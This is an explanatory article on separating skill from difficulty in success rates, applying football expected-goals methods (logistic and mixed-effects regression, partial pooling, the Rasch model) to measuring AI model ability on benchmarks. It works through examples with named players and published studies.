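# Separating AI model ability from item difficulty in benchmarks: adjusting and pooling, as in shot-quality models

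## The shared problem and the statistics it needs

A success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, depends on both the skill of whoever made the attempts and the difficulty of what they attempted. The rate alone cannot separate the two. Football analysts face this problem when they measure finishing, a player's skill at turning shots into goals. Evaluators of artificial intelligence face it when they report the percentage of items that an AI model gets right on a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks.

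Differences in shot difficulty can make equally good finishers look unequal. Suppose that every player scores 20% of shots from close range and 5% from long range. A striker who takes 50 close shots and 10 long ones will score 10.5 goals on average, a rate of 17.5%. A midfielder who takes 10 close shots and 50 long ones will score 4.5, or 7.5%. The striker's rate is more than double the midfielder's, even though they finish equally well from each distance. Real players also differ in the shots they take. Davis and Robberechts (2024) note in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* that a low conversion rate may only reflect a habit of taking speculative shots. Similarly, an AI model tested mostly on easy items would score higher than an equally able model tested mostly on hard ones.

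Football analysts separate a player's skill from the difficulty of his shots in two steps. First, they estimate how likely each shot was to go in, given its location and other recorded circumstances, and compare the player's results with those estimates. Then they pull each player's estimate towards the average, because most players take too few shots for the raw figure to be reliable. Whether this method can also separate an AI model's ability from the difficulty of benchmark items depends on how similar the two kinds of data are.

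### Two records side by side

A football data provider stores one row for each shot, and an evaluator stores one row for each answer. Most parts of one row have a counterpart in the other.

| Part of the record | Shot record | Benchmark record |
|---|---|---|
| Who tried | Player | AI model |
| What they tried | One shot | One item |
| Outcome | Goal (1) or no goal (0) | Right (1) or wrong (0) |
| Recorded clues to difficulty | Distance, angle, body part, pressure from defenders | Time a skilled person needs, topic, the writer's difficulty label |
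| Unrecorded difficulty | An awkward bounce | A misleading phrase in the question |
| Example row | Player A, 11 metres, 37 degrees, 1 | AI model X, item 212, 0 |

The recorded clues are covariates, features that help to predict success. The angle in a shot record is the opening between the two posts as seen from the ball. It adds information that distance doesn't give, since a player near the end line can be close to the goal and still have very little to aim at. *What If They Took the Shot?* (Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues, 2025) describes each shot with 17 columns of covariates, including the goalkeeper's distance from the centre of the goal and the number of opponents between the ball and the posts.

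Many AI models can answer the same benchmark item, but no two players ever take the same shot. If forty models answer item 212, the share that fail is direct evidence of how hard it is. An analyst can judge a shot's difficulty only from its resemblance to other shots, as measured by covariates, whereas an evaluator can use covariates, the answers of other AI models, or both.

Tests of AI agents, which use software tools to finish tasks in many steps, need to record the scaffold as well as the AI model and the task. The scaffold is the software that gives the AI model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) records all three. An agent's success depends on both the AI model and the scaffold, much as a striker's goals depend partly on the team.

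### Log-odds and logistic regression

To separate skill from difficulty, an analyst needs a scale on which one can offset the other. Percentages are a poor choice because they stop at 100%. If good finishers added ten percentage points to every shot's chance, a 95% chance would become 105%. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper limit, and their logarithm has no lower limit either. The log-odds of a chance p are log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm, and are zero at an even chance.

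| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds | Chance after adding 1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.94 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 | 48% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 89% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 96% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 98% |

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to a chance. As the last column of the table shows, the same step in log-odds raises an even chance by 23 percentage points but a 95% chance by only 3. An advantage in skill can therefore stay constant in log-odds while its effect on the success rate shrinks near 0% or 100%.

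Logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome on this scale. It treats the log-odds of success as a sum of contributions. For a shot, the sum might be:

log-odds of a goal = baseline + (a × distance) + (b × angle) + player's effect

Software then finds the values of the baseline, a, b and the player effects that best fit the recorded goals and misses. In *Bayes-xG*, Scholtes and Karakuş (2023) fitted regressions of this kind to about 10,000 English Premier League shots, starting with distance and angle, then adding other covariates.

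With an invented baseline of 0.3 and an invented value for a of −0.15 per metre, and leaving out the angle, a shot from 10 metres has log-odds of 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, a 23% chance. A shot from 20 metres has log-odds of −2.7, a 6% chance. A player whose effect is +0.2 raises the first chance to 27% and the second to just under 8%. That player has the better chance from every distance, but the gain is nearly four percentage points at 10 metres and a little over one at 20. Mahmudlu and colleagues conclude that the size of one player's advantage over another, counted in goals, depends on the set of shots used to compare them.

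### Fixed effects, random effects and pooling

Each contribution to the sum is an effect, and a regression can treat it in one of two ways. The first is as a fixed effect, which the software estimates from the data that bear on it, without assuming anything about how it relates to other effects. Distance is usually treated as a fixed effect because it has only one slope to estimate, and every shot helps to estimate it.

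An analyst who treats player effects as random effects assumes that they all come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates the width of that curve along with the effects. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* defines random effects as the deviations of groups from an overall mean. The word "random" refers to the assumed distribution and does not imply that finishing is a matter of luck. A regression with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed-effects regression.

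The choice matters most for players with few shots, such as one who has scored two goals from three. With no pooling, each player's estimate uses only that player's shots, so this player's scoring rate would be estimated at 67%. Complete pooling assumes that players do not differ and gives everyone the overall rate. In the data that Mahmudlu and colleagues used to fit their regressions, 1,699 players scored 2,378 goals from 25,253 shots, so the overall rate was 9.4%, or −2.26 in log-odds.

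Neither answer is sensible. An average player with three average shots scores at least twice about once in 40 tries. If all 1,699 players took three such shots, about 42 would do it by luck alone, and without pooling we would call all 42 phenomena. With complete pooling, we would miss a real phenomenon however many goals the player went on to score.

Partial pooling puts the player's estimate between 9.4% and 67%. After three shots, the estimate is close to 9.4%. If the player kept scoring twice in every three shots, it would move towards 67% as the shots accumulated. It would move faster if the estimated width of the bell curve were larger, because an unusual record is more believable when players in general differ widely. Complete pooling assumes a width of zero and no pooling assumes an infinite width, as a tutorial for the statistics program Stan explains, while partial pooling estimates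 the width from the data.

The tutorial's example comes from baseball, with 18 batters who had each batted 45 times at the start of the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, an average of 0.400. Partial pooling on the log-odds scale reduced this to 0.29, close to the group's 0.27. Clemente then hit 0.346 over the rest of the season, so partial pooling lowered his estimate too much. Across all 18 batters, though, the early averages missed the later ones by about six percentage points per batter, while the partially pooled estimates missed by about three. Predicting 0.27 for everybody would have done roughly as well. Forty-five attempts each were too few to establish that the batters differed at all, and the estimated width of the curve was so uncertain that its plausible range reached almost to zero.

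AI evaluators have begun to use these methods. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that analyses without partial pooling, which it calls "flat", tend to exaggerate differences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied mixed-effects regressions to 22 AI models on three benchmarks, treating the difficulty of each question as a random effect. NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes the technique as established in other fields but not common among AI evaluators.

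### The Rasch model

Educational testing faced the problem of separating skill from difficulty long before AI evaluation did, with pupils and test questions in place of AI models and items. In the 1950s, the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs gave the mathematician Georg Rasch children's reading-test results to analyse, as Tymms recounts in *Reviewing Rasch decisions*. Rasch also advised military psychologists and an educational research institute, and an obituary, *Georg Rasch 1901–1980*, traces his method to this consulting work. The method was meant to measure a person in a way that did not depend on which questions the person answered. Wright calls such a measure the grail of psychological measurement in *Foreword to Probabilistic Models*, his preface to a later edition of Rasch's 1960 book.

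The formula is short:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

If an AI model has an ability of 1.2 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5, the log-odds of a right answer are the difference, 0.7, and the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or 67%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. In a paper for the Fourth Berkeley Symposium, Rasch wrote the same relation as a product, in which the odds of a right answer are a number for the person times a number for the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns this product into the difference above.

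Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, shows that when two AI models face the same item, the ratio of their odds of success depends only on the gap between their abilities. An AI model that is ahead by 1 has 2.7 times its rival's odds on any item, easy or hard. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so only gaps are meaningful, and the analyst has to set the zero point by convention, for instance at the average item's difficulty.

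The Rasch model is a logistic regression with one effect for each AI model, one for each item and no covariates. Replacing the item's effect with contributions from distance and angle gives the football regression. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explicitly translates the school setting to benchmarks, with language models as the respondents and correctness as the response. The Rasch formula is short because it makes a strong assumption, that one AI model's lead over another is the same on every item. An AI model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding will violate this assumption.

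### Who chooses the attempts, and how many there are

Players choose their shots, within the limits that opponents and teammates set. Mahmudlu and colleagues point out that a forward has to find space, receive the ball and decide to shoot before finishing matters. The difficulty of a player's shots therefore depends partly on the player's role and judgement, and comparing two players' scoring rates means little without adjusting for it.

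Evaluators choose the items, and they typically give several AI models the same set, so each AI model faces the same difficulty. Under the Rasch model, evaluators can then compare plain percentages without adjusting for difficulty, even though a percentage treats all items alike, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) counts against it. Stanford AIMS Lab proves this by showing that, when the items are the same, the number of right answers holds all the information about ability in the data. Adjustment becomes important when AI models have answered different items. In the collection of agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, only 9 of 54 AI models appeared on all nine benchmarks.

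AI evaluations also usually have far more attempts to analyze than football does. In Europe's five biggest leagues, only 9% of the players who take any shots take more than 50 in a season, according to Davis and Robberechts, and those players score from about 11% of their shots. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses more than 5,000 questions and 192 AI models. An evaluator can also ask an AI model the same question repeatedly and count how often it answers correctly. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the question, and no football player gets exactly the same shot twice.

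On the log-odds scale, a player who scores on 11% of 50 shots has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 0.45. For an AI model that gets half of 5,000 separate items right, it is about 0.03, so partial pooling has almost nothing to correct. But a single task for agents can cost hundreds of dollars to run, as Luettgau and colleagues observe, and the smallest benchmark in the collection of Hardy and colleagues has 33 tasks. An AI model that solves half of them has a standard error of 0.35, not far from the player's. How strongly partial pooling should then pull its estimate towards the average depends on how much the AI models in the comparison really differ.

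## Estimating a shooter's effect after adjusting for distance and angle

To work out how hard a shot was, an analyst starts with where the player struck the ball, which data companies store as a pair of coordinates. One such company, StatsBomb, uses a grid 120 units long and 80 wide for the pitch, with the centre of the goal at (120, 40) and the posts at (120, 36) and (120, 44). A real goal is eight yards wide, so a unit is roughly a yard.

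### From coordinates to a chance of scoring

For a shot from the point (x, y), Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance to the centre of the goal:

distance = √((120 − x)² + (40 − y)²)

Mahmudlu and colleagues compute the goal-opening angle from a = (120 − x, 36 − y) and b = (120 − x, 44 − y), the steps that lead from the ball to the posts:

angle = arccos((a · b) / (|a| × |b|))

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |a| and |b| are the distances to the two posts.

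A shot from (108, 35) is 12 units from the end line and 5 units off centre, so its distance from the centre of the goal is √(144 + 25) = 13. The vectors from the shot to the posts are (12, 1) and (12, 9), which gives a · b = 153. The posts are 12.04 and 15 units away, so the angle is arccos(153/180.6), or 32 degrees. A shot from (115, 28) has an angle of only 15 degrees, but it is also 13 units from the centre of the goal, so a model that used only distance would rate the two shots as equally hard.

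The next step is a context regression, a logistic regression that uses only the circumstances of the shot. The simplest one that Scholtes and Karakuş fitted is:

log-odds of a goal = β₀ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × angle + β₃ × (distance × angle)

The last term allows a wide angle to matter more at some distances than at others. Once software has fitted the β values, the regression's predicted chance that a shot scores is the shot's expected goals, or xG.

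In *Estimating Player Impact over Time*, Tureen and Chen fitted a similar regression, without the product term, to 39,859 shots from five Premier League seasons. With the other covariates held equal, an extra 7.5 units of distance multiplied the odds of a goal by 0.60, and an extra 16 degrees of angle multiplied them by 1.65. The average shot in their data was 17.3 units from goal, at an angle of 27 degrees. We assume that such a shot goes in 9.4% of the time, the scoring rate in the shots Mahmudlu and colleagues used for their regressions, so its log-odds are −2.26. The shot from (108, 35) is closer, which adds 0.29, and has a wider angle, which adds 0.16. This gives it log-odds of −1.81 and an xG of 0.14. By the same calculation, the shot from (115, 28) has an xG of 0.09.

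Distance and angle omit much of the information that helps predict whether a shot will score. Scholtes and Karakuş measured the accuracy of their regressions on 63,309 shots with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 for a goal, 0 for a miss). Predicting the overall scoring rate for every shot would give about 0.093. Using distance, angle and their product lowered the score to 0.086. Adding covariates such as the goalkeeper's position, the number of players between ball and goal and the body part used lowered it to 0.076, close to the 0.075 of StatsBomb's own undisclosed method. Distance and angle therefore accounted for less than half of the improvement from 0.093 to 0.076.

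### Adding the player

The analyst now adds one term for whoever took the shot:

log-odds of a goal = context + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The context is the sum of contributions from the covariates, uᵢ is the effect of player i, and N(0, σ²) is the bell curve of player effects, with width σ. The regression adjusts for recorded difficulty and partially pools the player effects, and the software estimates both parts together. Subtracting ready-made xG values from goals instead could bias the estimates, because those values may already reflect some of the players' skill.

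A player's effect multiplies the odds of scoring on every shot by the same factor, e^u. An effect of 0.14 gives a factor of 1.15, so the odds are 15% higher. Mahmudlu and colleagues estimated σ at 0.088. A player one σ above average has odds about 9% higher than an average player's, which would raise the chance of scoring at (108, 35) from 14.1% to 15.2%.

Analysts choose σ in different ways. Mahmudlu and colleagues estimated it from the data, starting from a loose assumption that it was probably below 1. StatsBomb's *Quantifying Finishing Skill* (2017) set it to 0.1 by hand. An earlier version had allowed a much larger σ, and a few unexpected players rose in the rankings because they had scored from a large share of very few chances. HockeyViz's *Magnus 6*, a regression for ice hockey, also pulls players' effects toward zero, by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of each effect.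 The strength of that penalty corresponds to a σ of about 0.1.

### How much of a player's lead survives

The pull towards zero is easy to work out by hand. Each shot carries a certain amount of information about the player's effect, equal to p(1 − p), where p is the shot's xG. A hundred shots at an xG of 0.10 carry 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. The bell curve acts like additional information, in the amount of 1/σ², that the player is average. The estimated effect is then approximately:

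u ≈ (goals − total xG) / (information + 1/σ²)

The numerator is the player's goals above expectation, or GAX. Pooling adds 1/σ² to the denominator, so the share of the player's apparent advantage that remains is information / (information + 1/σ²). The information here is 9. If σ is 0.088, 1/σ² is 129 and the share is 9/138, or 6.5%. If σ is 0.2, 1/σ² is 25 and the share is 9/34, or 26%.

Suppose a player scores 15 goals from these hundred shots, five more than expected. Without pooling, the estimated effect would be 5/9, or 0.56. Pooling with σ at 0.088 reduces it to 0.036, which raises the chance of scoring from each shot from 10% to 10.3%. With σ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.147 and the chance is 11.4%. Over the next hundred similar shots, we should expect the player to beat the average by only 0.3 goals if σ is 0.088, or 1.4 if it is 0.2.

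This calculation treats σ and the xG values as known, and it fixes the information at its value for an average player. The second simplification distorts large effects. The exact unpooled estimate, for example, is 0.46, not 0.56. The error is small after pooling because the estimates are then close to zero. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.036 and 0.145.

| Shots at an xG of 0.10 | Information | Share surviving if σ = 0.088 | Share surviving if σ = 0.2 |
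|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3% | 15% |
| 100 | 9 | 6.5% | 26% |
| 500 | 45 | 26% | 64% |
| 1,500 | 135 | 51% | 84% |

Few players ever reach the lower rows. The StatsBomb analysis covered Europe's five biggest leagues from 2010 to 2017, and only five of its 3,906 players took more than 500 shots. The kind of shot matters as well as the number. A hundred long-range efforts at an xG of 0.03 carry information of 2.9, while a hundred good chances at 0.30 carry 21. (An AI model that gets half of 5,000 items right supplies 1,250.)

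Mahmudlu and colleagues could not estimate σ precisely. Their 95% interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the regression's assumptions hold, runs from 0.004 to 0.205. The share of a hundred-shot advantage that survives ranges from almost none at the bottom of that interval to 27% at the top. Both values in the table are therefore compatible with their data.

### Position effects and player effects in the Premier League

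A player's effect includes whatever the covariates don't explain, even if it has nothing to do with finishing. Scholtes and Karakuş demonstrated this by estimating an effect for each position instead of each player, using 10,242 Premier League shots (9,410 from 2015 and the rest from 2003). With only distance, angle and their product as covariates, the position effects raised the chance of a goal by an average of 1.9 percentage points for attacking midfielders and 0.9 for strikers, and lowered it by 0.6 for other midfielders and 4.2 for defenders.

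With the richer covariates, these differences nearly vanished, and few shots' estimates changed by more than one point. Attackers had looked like better finishers because they get chances, such as one-on-ones with the goalkeeper, that distance and angle describe badly. The same thing happened in the Spanish and German leagues.

Scholtes and Karakuş then kept the richer covariates and replaced the positions with players. Fitting an effect for every player would have taken a lot of computing, so they gave six players their own effects and put all the others into a single group. They chose the six from players with at least 50 shots, based on the share of shots each had scored.

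| Player | Shots | Goals | Share scored | Reputation as a finisher built into the starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Pirès | 56 | 14 | 25.0% | Yes |
| Sergio Agüero | 112 | 20 | 17.9% | Yes |
| Jamie Vardy | 111 | 19 | 17.1% | Yes |
| Philippe Coutinho | 105 | 8 | 7.6% | Yes |
| Ross Barkley | 82 | 6 | 7.3% | No |
| Jonjo Shelvey | 51 | 0 | 0.0% | No |

Some player effects remained. Pirès's effect raised the chance of scoring on some of his shots by as much as 30 percentage points, and Shelvey's was clearly negative. Agüero and Vardy scored from almost the same share of their shots, but Agüero's effect was considerably larger because more of Vardy's chances were easy. In the German data, Pierre-Emerick Aubameyang's effect was mostly negative even though he scored from 22 of 107 shots (21%).

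These comparisons show what the adjustment does, but they are weak evidence that players differ. An analyst who picks the players with the best and worst scoring rates in a league will pick those who were lucky or unlucky, along with any who are truly good or bad. A player with a 5% chance of scoring on each shot will miss 51 in a row about 7% of the time, so a league with dozens of regular shooters could easily produce a record like Shelvey's by chance.

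Partial pooling should correct for this, but it had little effect here. The starting assumption allowed σ to be 5 or more, over fifty times the later estimate of 0.088. The regression had only seven groups, six of them chosen for unusual records, so the data could not bring σ down to a value typical of players in general. Scholtes and Karakuş also tilted the bell curve towards positive effects for the four players with a reputation for attacking talent, but the curve was so wide that the tilt probably mattered less than the width. They reported that the adjusted xG totals were closer to the players' actual goals than the unadjusted ones, which was bound to happen because they had used the same goals to estimate the effects.

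### A test on later matches

Mahmudlu and colleagues avoided both problems by giving every player an effect and testing their regressions on matches not used to fit them. They used 35,700 open-play shots from the 2015/16 season in England, Spain, France and Italy. They fitted the regressions to shots taken up to the end of February, then predicted the outcomes of the 10,447 later shots, of which 1,064 were goals.

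They scored the predictions by log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the regression gave to what happened. A forecast of a 10% chance of scoring has a loss of 2.30 if the shot goes in and 0.11 if it does not, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Log loss on later shots |
|---|---|
| The same chance for every shot | 0.32946 |
| Context regression | 0.26687 |
| Context regression with player effects | 0.26677 |

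Accounting for the circumstances of the shot reduced log loss by 0.063. Adding the shooter's identity reduced it by a further 0.0001, about one six-hundredth as much. The 95% interval for this second reduction, 0.000009 to 0.000198, barely excludes zero.

Such a small gain does not prove that players finish equally well. Log loss is poor at detecting differences of this size because most of the uncertainty about a shot is luck. If σ is 0.088, even perfect knowledge of every player's effect would improve the log loss by only about 0.0003. Mahmudlu and colleagues point out that the low estimate of σ could reflect players who really are alike, too few goals to tell them apart, the pooling itself, or aspects of finishing that the regression leaves out. When they repeated the fit with looser starting assumptions, the estimate rose only to 0.093.

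### Two strikers on the same shots

An analyst can use the fitted regression to estimate how many goals one player would have scored from another's chances. Mahmudlu and colleagues did this for Vardy, then at Leicester City, and Olivier Giroud of Arsenal. Vardy had scored 19 goals from 110 eligible shots, and Giroud 15 from 102.

Their software produces 4,000 sets of coefficients, all plausible given the data, rather than a single best set. For each set, they calculated both players' chances on every shot, added up each player's chances and subtracted one total from the other. The spread of the 4,000 differences shows how uncertain the comparison is. Comparing two separately calculated intervals would give the wrong answer, because an error in, say, the effect of distance moves both players' totals in the same direction and largely cancels out in the difference.

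| Shots | xG with the actual shooter | xG with the other player | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardy's 110 | 19.65 | 19.60 (Giroud) | −0.05 | −4.0 to +3.9 |
| Giroud's 102 | 13.41 | 13.45 (Vardy) | +0.04 | −3.0 to +3.1 |

The best estimate is that it would have made no difference, but the intervals are wide enough that either man could be better by three or four goals. The data do not show which of them finishes better, or that the two are equal. A similar comparison between two Sassuolo forwards, Domenico Berardi and Nicola Sansone, was also inconclusive. That regression also had to extrapolate, because ten of Berardi's 75 shots came from angles outside the range of Sansone's shots.

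The two players' chances also show why adjusting for distance and angle is not enough. Giroud shot from closer in, with 59 of his 102 shots in the nearest quarter of all shots, against 40 of Vardy's 110, and he usually had a wider view of the goal. His chances look easier when judged by distance and angle alone. With the full set of covariates, Vardy's look easier, with an average xG of 0.18 against Giroud's 0.13. One recorded difference is pressure from defenders, which Giroud faced on 29 of the 79 shots used for fitting and Vardy on 19 of 85.

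### Simulated players whose skill is known

Nobody can observe what Giroud would have done with Vardy's chances, so such comparisons can't be checked against real data. Mahmudlu and colleagues instead simulated 20 players with known effects, drawn from a bell curve of width 0.2. They gave each player shots with realistic circumstances, generated goals and misses at random, and fitted the regression to the results. They then compared every pair of players on 32 fixed shots, for a total of 6,080 comparisons. In 1,763 of them, the players' true chances of scoring differed by more than one percentage point, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference.

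| Shots per player | Typical error in the estimated difference | Average width of the 95% interval | Meaningful differences established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.3 points | 15.6 points | 0 of 1,763 |
| 60 | 2.0 points | 10.4 points | 0 of 1,763 |
| 300 | 1.4 points | 5.0 points | 0 of 1,763 |

More shots made the estimates more accurate, but even with 300 shots per player, every 95% interval for a meaningful difference included zero.

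The hand calculation shows why. At an xG of 0.10, 300 shots provide information of 27, and a σ of 0.2 adds 25, for a total of 52. The uncertainty is then 1/√52, or 0.14, in each player's effect and 0.20 in the difference between two players. For the interval to exclude zero, the pooled estimates have to be nearly 0.4 apart. Since only about half of an apparent gap survives pooling, the raw gap has to be about 0.74, so one player's odds have to be about twice the other's. Professional strikers rarely differ that much. The count of zero might not repeat exactly, because it comes from a single simulation in which all the comparisons involve the same 20 players, but the arithmetic makes a very different result unlikely.

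An inconclusive estimate can still be useful. In the simulation, estimates based on 300 shots per player identified the better finisher 82% of the time. In the StatsBomb analysis of nearly 4,000 players, only a handful had effects that differed from zero, even at a lenient 75% level, but the analyst argued that a club buying a striker should still consider such estimates as a calculated gamble. The club has to sign somebody, so it can reasonably act on odds of three to one. It should expect worse odds than in the simulation, however, because the simulated players differed from one another more than twice as much as real players do by the best estimate, and most real players have taken far fewer than 300 shots.

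### Letting the effect vary with distance and angle

A single effect per player implies that the better of two finishers is better from everywhere. Many football followers would disagree, since some players are known for long shots and others for tap-ins. Mahmudlu and colleagues allowed for this by adding player-specific slopes:

log-odds of a goal = context + uᵢ + v₁ᵢ × distance + v₂ᵢ × angle + v₃ᵢ × pressure

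Each slope measures how far a player departs from the usual effect of that covariate, and the slopes for each covariate follow their own normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose a player has average finishing overall and a distance slope of +0.15 per standard deviation (about 7.5 units). The player's odds of scoring are 16% better than an average player's from 7.5 units further out than usual, and 14% worse from 7.5 units closer in. Whether this player is the right choice could therefore depend on where the chances come from.

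The data are barely enough to estimate three more numbers for each player, 5,097 in all. If a player always shoots from about the same distance, the shots provide almost no information about a distance slope, however many there are. Adding the slopes improved the log loss on the later matches by 0.00001, with an interval that included zero. It also reversed the signs of both differences between Giroud and Vardy, which shows that those signs meant little. For 14 of the slopes, repeated runs of the software differed by more than the standard Mahmudlu and colleagues had set, so they treated this version as provisional.

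In their simulation, with 300 shots per player, slopes made it possible to establish 169 of the 2,299 meaningful differences. But 52 of the confident findings, nearly a quarter, were about differences smaller than one percentage point. The StatsBomb analyst could think of at least four separate finishing skills (stronger foot, weaker foot, head and long range) and expected that splitting the shots among them would make the intervals much wider.

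A slope can also measure how a player changes over time. Tureen and Chen gave each player a slope for the number of seasons played, to find out who was improving faster than the league. The slopes of their leading forwards were close to zero. When they tried the same approach on players carrying the ball into the penalty area, the software did not reach a stable estimate.

### What an estimate net of shot quality leaves out

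A player's effect measures finishing net of shot quality, so it gives no credit for getting into good positions. HockeyViz states this openly for ice hockey. Its regression assumes that all the skaters on the ice jointly produce a shot of a certain xG, that the shooter can then improve or spoil it, and that the goaltender can do the same afterwards:

log-odds of a goal = context + shooter's effect + goaltender's effect

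A player who receives the puck in a poor position and skates it to a better one will score more often. This gain appears in xG, so the player's finishing estimate does not reflect the skill that produced the extra goals. HockeyViz even expects the finishing estimate to fall, since goals are easier to score from the new position, though it would stay the same if the regression measured difficulty perfectly.

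The goaltender's effect has the same limit. It covers only shots already taken, so a goaltender who prevents shots by handling the puck well gets no credit for it. In the 2021–22 season, HockeyViz estimated that facing Ilya Sorokin turned a 9% chance into about 8%, while facing Kevin Lankinen turned it into about 10%. The football regressions described above have no goalkeeper effect at all, so a striker who happened to face weak goalkeepers would look like a better finisher.

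Noel (2025), in *Expected by Whom?*, also concluded that goalscorers are defined more by their ability to reach good scoring positions than by their finishing. He predicted shots in the National Hockey League, first from their circumstances alone and then with measures of how far the shooter and the goaltender had beaten expectation in the past. The added measures improved accuracy by 1% to 5% on two later seasons, and part of that improvement came from the goaltender measures. The xG from the first step remained by far the most useful predictor. These results fit Noel's conclusion but do not test it, since he did not measure how players reach good scoring positions.

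Son Heung-min and Erling Haaland had scored almost the same number of Premier League goals. Tureen and Chen's figures for the two players show how much an adjusted estimate can leave out.

| | Son | Haaland |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 365 | 336 |
| Goals | 69 | 68 |
| Total xG | 48.4 | 61.75 |
| Average distance, in units | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Average angle, in degrees | 25 | 36 |
| Estimated effect among forwards | 0.42 | 0.14 |

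Son ranked first among 153 forwards and Haaland twelfth. Haaland scored mostly because his chances were good, and the regression adjusts for that quality even though he must have done much to create it. Son's effect is nearly five times the σ that Mahmudlu and colleagues estimated, so Tureen and Chen's regression must have had a much wider bell curve and therefore pooled less. It also had fewer covariates, so part of Son's effect could come from his chances being easier than the covariates show. Tureen and Chen did not test whether their player effects predict later shots.

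The choice of covariates determines which skills the estimate includes. The StatsBomb analyst left out whether a shot followed a successful dribble, reasoning that beating a defender can count as part of finishing. Adjusting for it would have removed players' credit for that skill. Tureen and Chen adjusted for the use of the weaker foot, which lowers the odds of a goal by 21%. Son, who took 39% of his shots with his weaker foot, therefore gets more credit for scoring those chances. Neither regression includes where the shot was heading or how hard the player hit it, so a hard shot into the corner that the goalkeeper saves counts the same as a weak one straight at him.

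For a club, the most important thing these estimates leave out may be what happens before the shot. Mahmudlu and colleagues warn that their comparison of Giroud and Vardy holds the chances fixed, whereas swapping the players would change who receives the ball, how teammates and defenders respond, and which shots anyone takes.

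## When the difficulty estimate already contains the skill being measured

Football analysts often measure finishing in two steps instead of giving each player a term in the regression. They first estimate the xG of every shot from its circumstances, ignoring who took it, and then measure the player's skill by GAX, which is goals minus total xG. The method is simple and works with any provider's xG values, but the player's own shots helped to determine those values.

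Suppose one player takes a quarter of all shots from a certain spot and scores 16% of them, while everyone else scores 12%. The overall rate is 13%, so the xG is 0.13. The player appears three percentage points better than expected, but the true lead over the others is four. In general, if a player takes a share s of the shots of some kind, comparing their scoring rate with xG shows only a fraction 1 − s of their lead over the others.

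Fitting difficulty and skill together avoids this, because the regression can attribute the extra goals to the player and leave the estimate for the spot at 12%. The player's skill is then measured by the player's effect, since the residuals no longer contain it. *Context-adjusted Player Evaluation for Twenty20 Cricket* (2026) uses part of this approach. To rate batters, it fits the bowlers' effects together with the circumstances of each ball, so runs scored off a strong bowler count for more. It never applies a player's own effect to that player's expected runs, because this "would cancel the skill being measured". The drawback is that a bowler who happened to face strong batters will look weaker than he is.

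The two-step and joint methods are closely related. In *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, Bajons and Kook (2025) prove that when xG comes from a logistic regression, GAX equals the "score" of the player's effect, which is the rate at which the fit improves as that effect increases from zero. GAX can therefore be used to test whether a player differs from the average, but it does not measure how large the difference is in log-odds. The usual test is not valid when xG comes from more flexible machine-learning methods.

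### Why good finishers do not stand out

Davis and Robberechts assumed that finishing skill exists and looked for reasons why GAX might not reveal it. They examined three hypotheses: players take too few shots, GAX includes shots it should leave out, and xG already contains some of the players' skill.

To test the first, they fitted an xG regression to 43,110 open-play shots, using only location, distance, angle and body part. They then sampled shots from realistic locations, raised the chance of scoring by a fixed percentage to represent a better finisher, and drew goals and misses at random. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of skill and number of shots.

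Lionel Messi has beaten his expected goals (xG) by roughly 25% over his career. A finisher who is 25% better than average and takes 100 shots a season has a 70.0% chance of beating his xG in at least four seasons out of five. For a finisher who is 10% better and takes 125 shots a season, the chance is 41.6%. For comparison, the chance of getting at least four heads in five tosses of a fair coin is 19%. In a single season of 100 shots, the finisher who is 25% better scores an average of 2.4 goals more than his xG, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so luck can easily hide his skill.

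The second hypothesis concerns the choice of shots. Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from 242 open-play shots over five Premier League seasons, against an xG of 20.85, which makes him look like a poor finisher. But he scored more than expected from 25 to 35 yards. Riyad Mahrez beat his xG by 14.61 goals in the same period, but 5.58 of that surplus came from 17 deflected shots. Splitting shots by type makes the first problem worse. For example, Pogba took too few long shots in each season for Davis and Robberechts to draw any conclusion.

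### Messi and the average player

The player who takes a quarter of the shots from one spot illustrates the third hypothesis. Messi took a tiny fraction of all shots in the big leagues but a larger fraction of the kind he favours, and players of similar quality took many of the other shots of that kind.

Davis and Robberechts measured the effect on 1,862 of Messi's open-play shots, from which he scored 375 goals. With an xG regression trained on the 2015/16 season without his shots, his GAX was 127.6. Adding 4,000 simulated shots by finishers 25% better than average to the training data lowered it to 120.8.

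The added shots made up roughly 8.5% of the enlarged training data, so they should raise expected scoring by 8.5% of 25%, or about 2%. Messi's total xG was 247, so his GAX should fall by about five goals, which is close to the observed fall of 6.8. Even adding this many shots by excellent finishers lowered his GAX by only about 5%.

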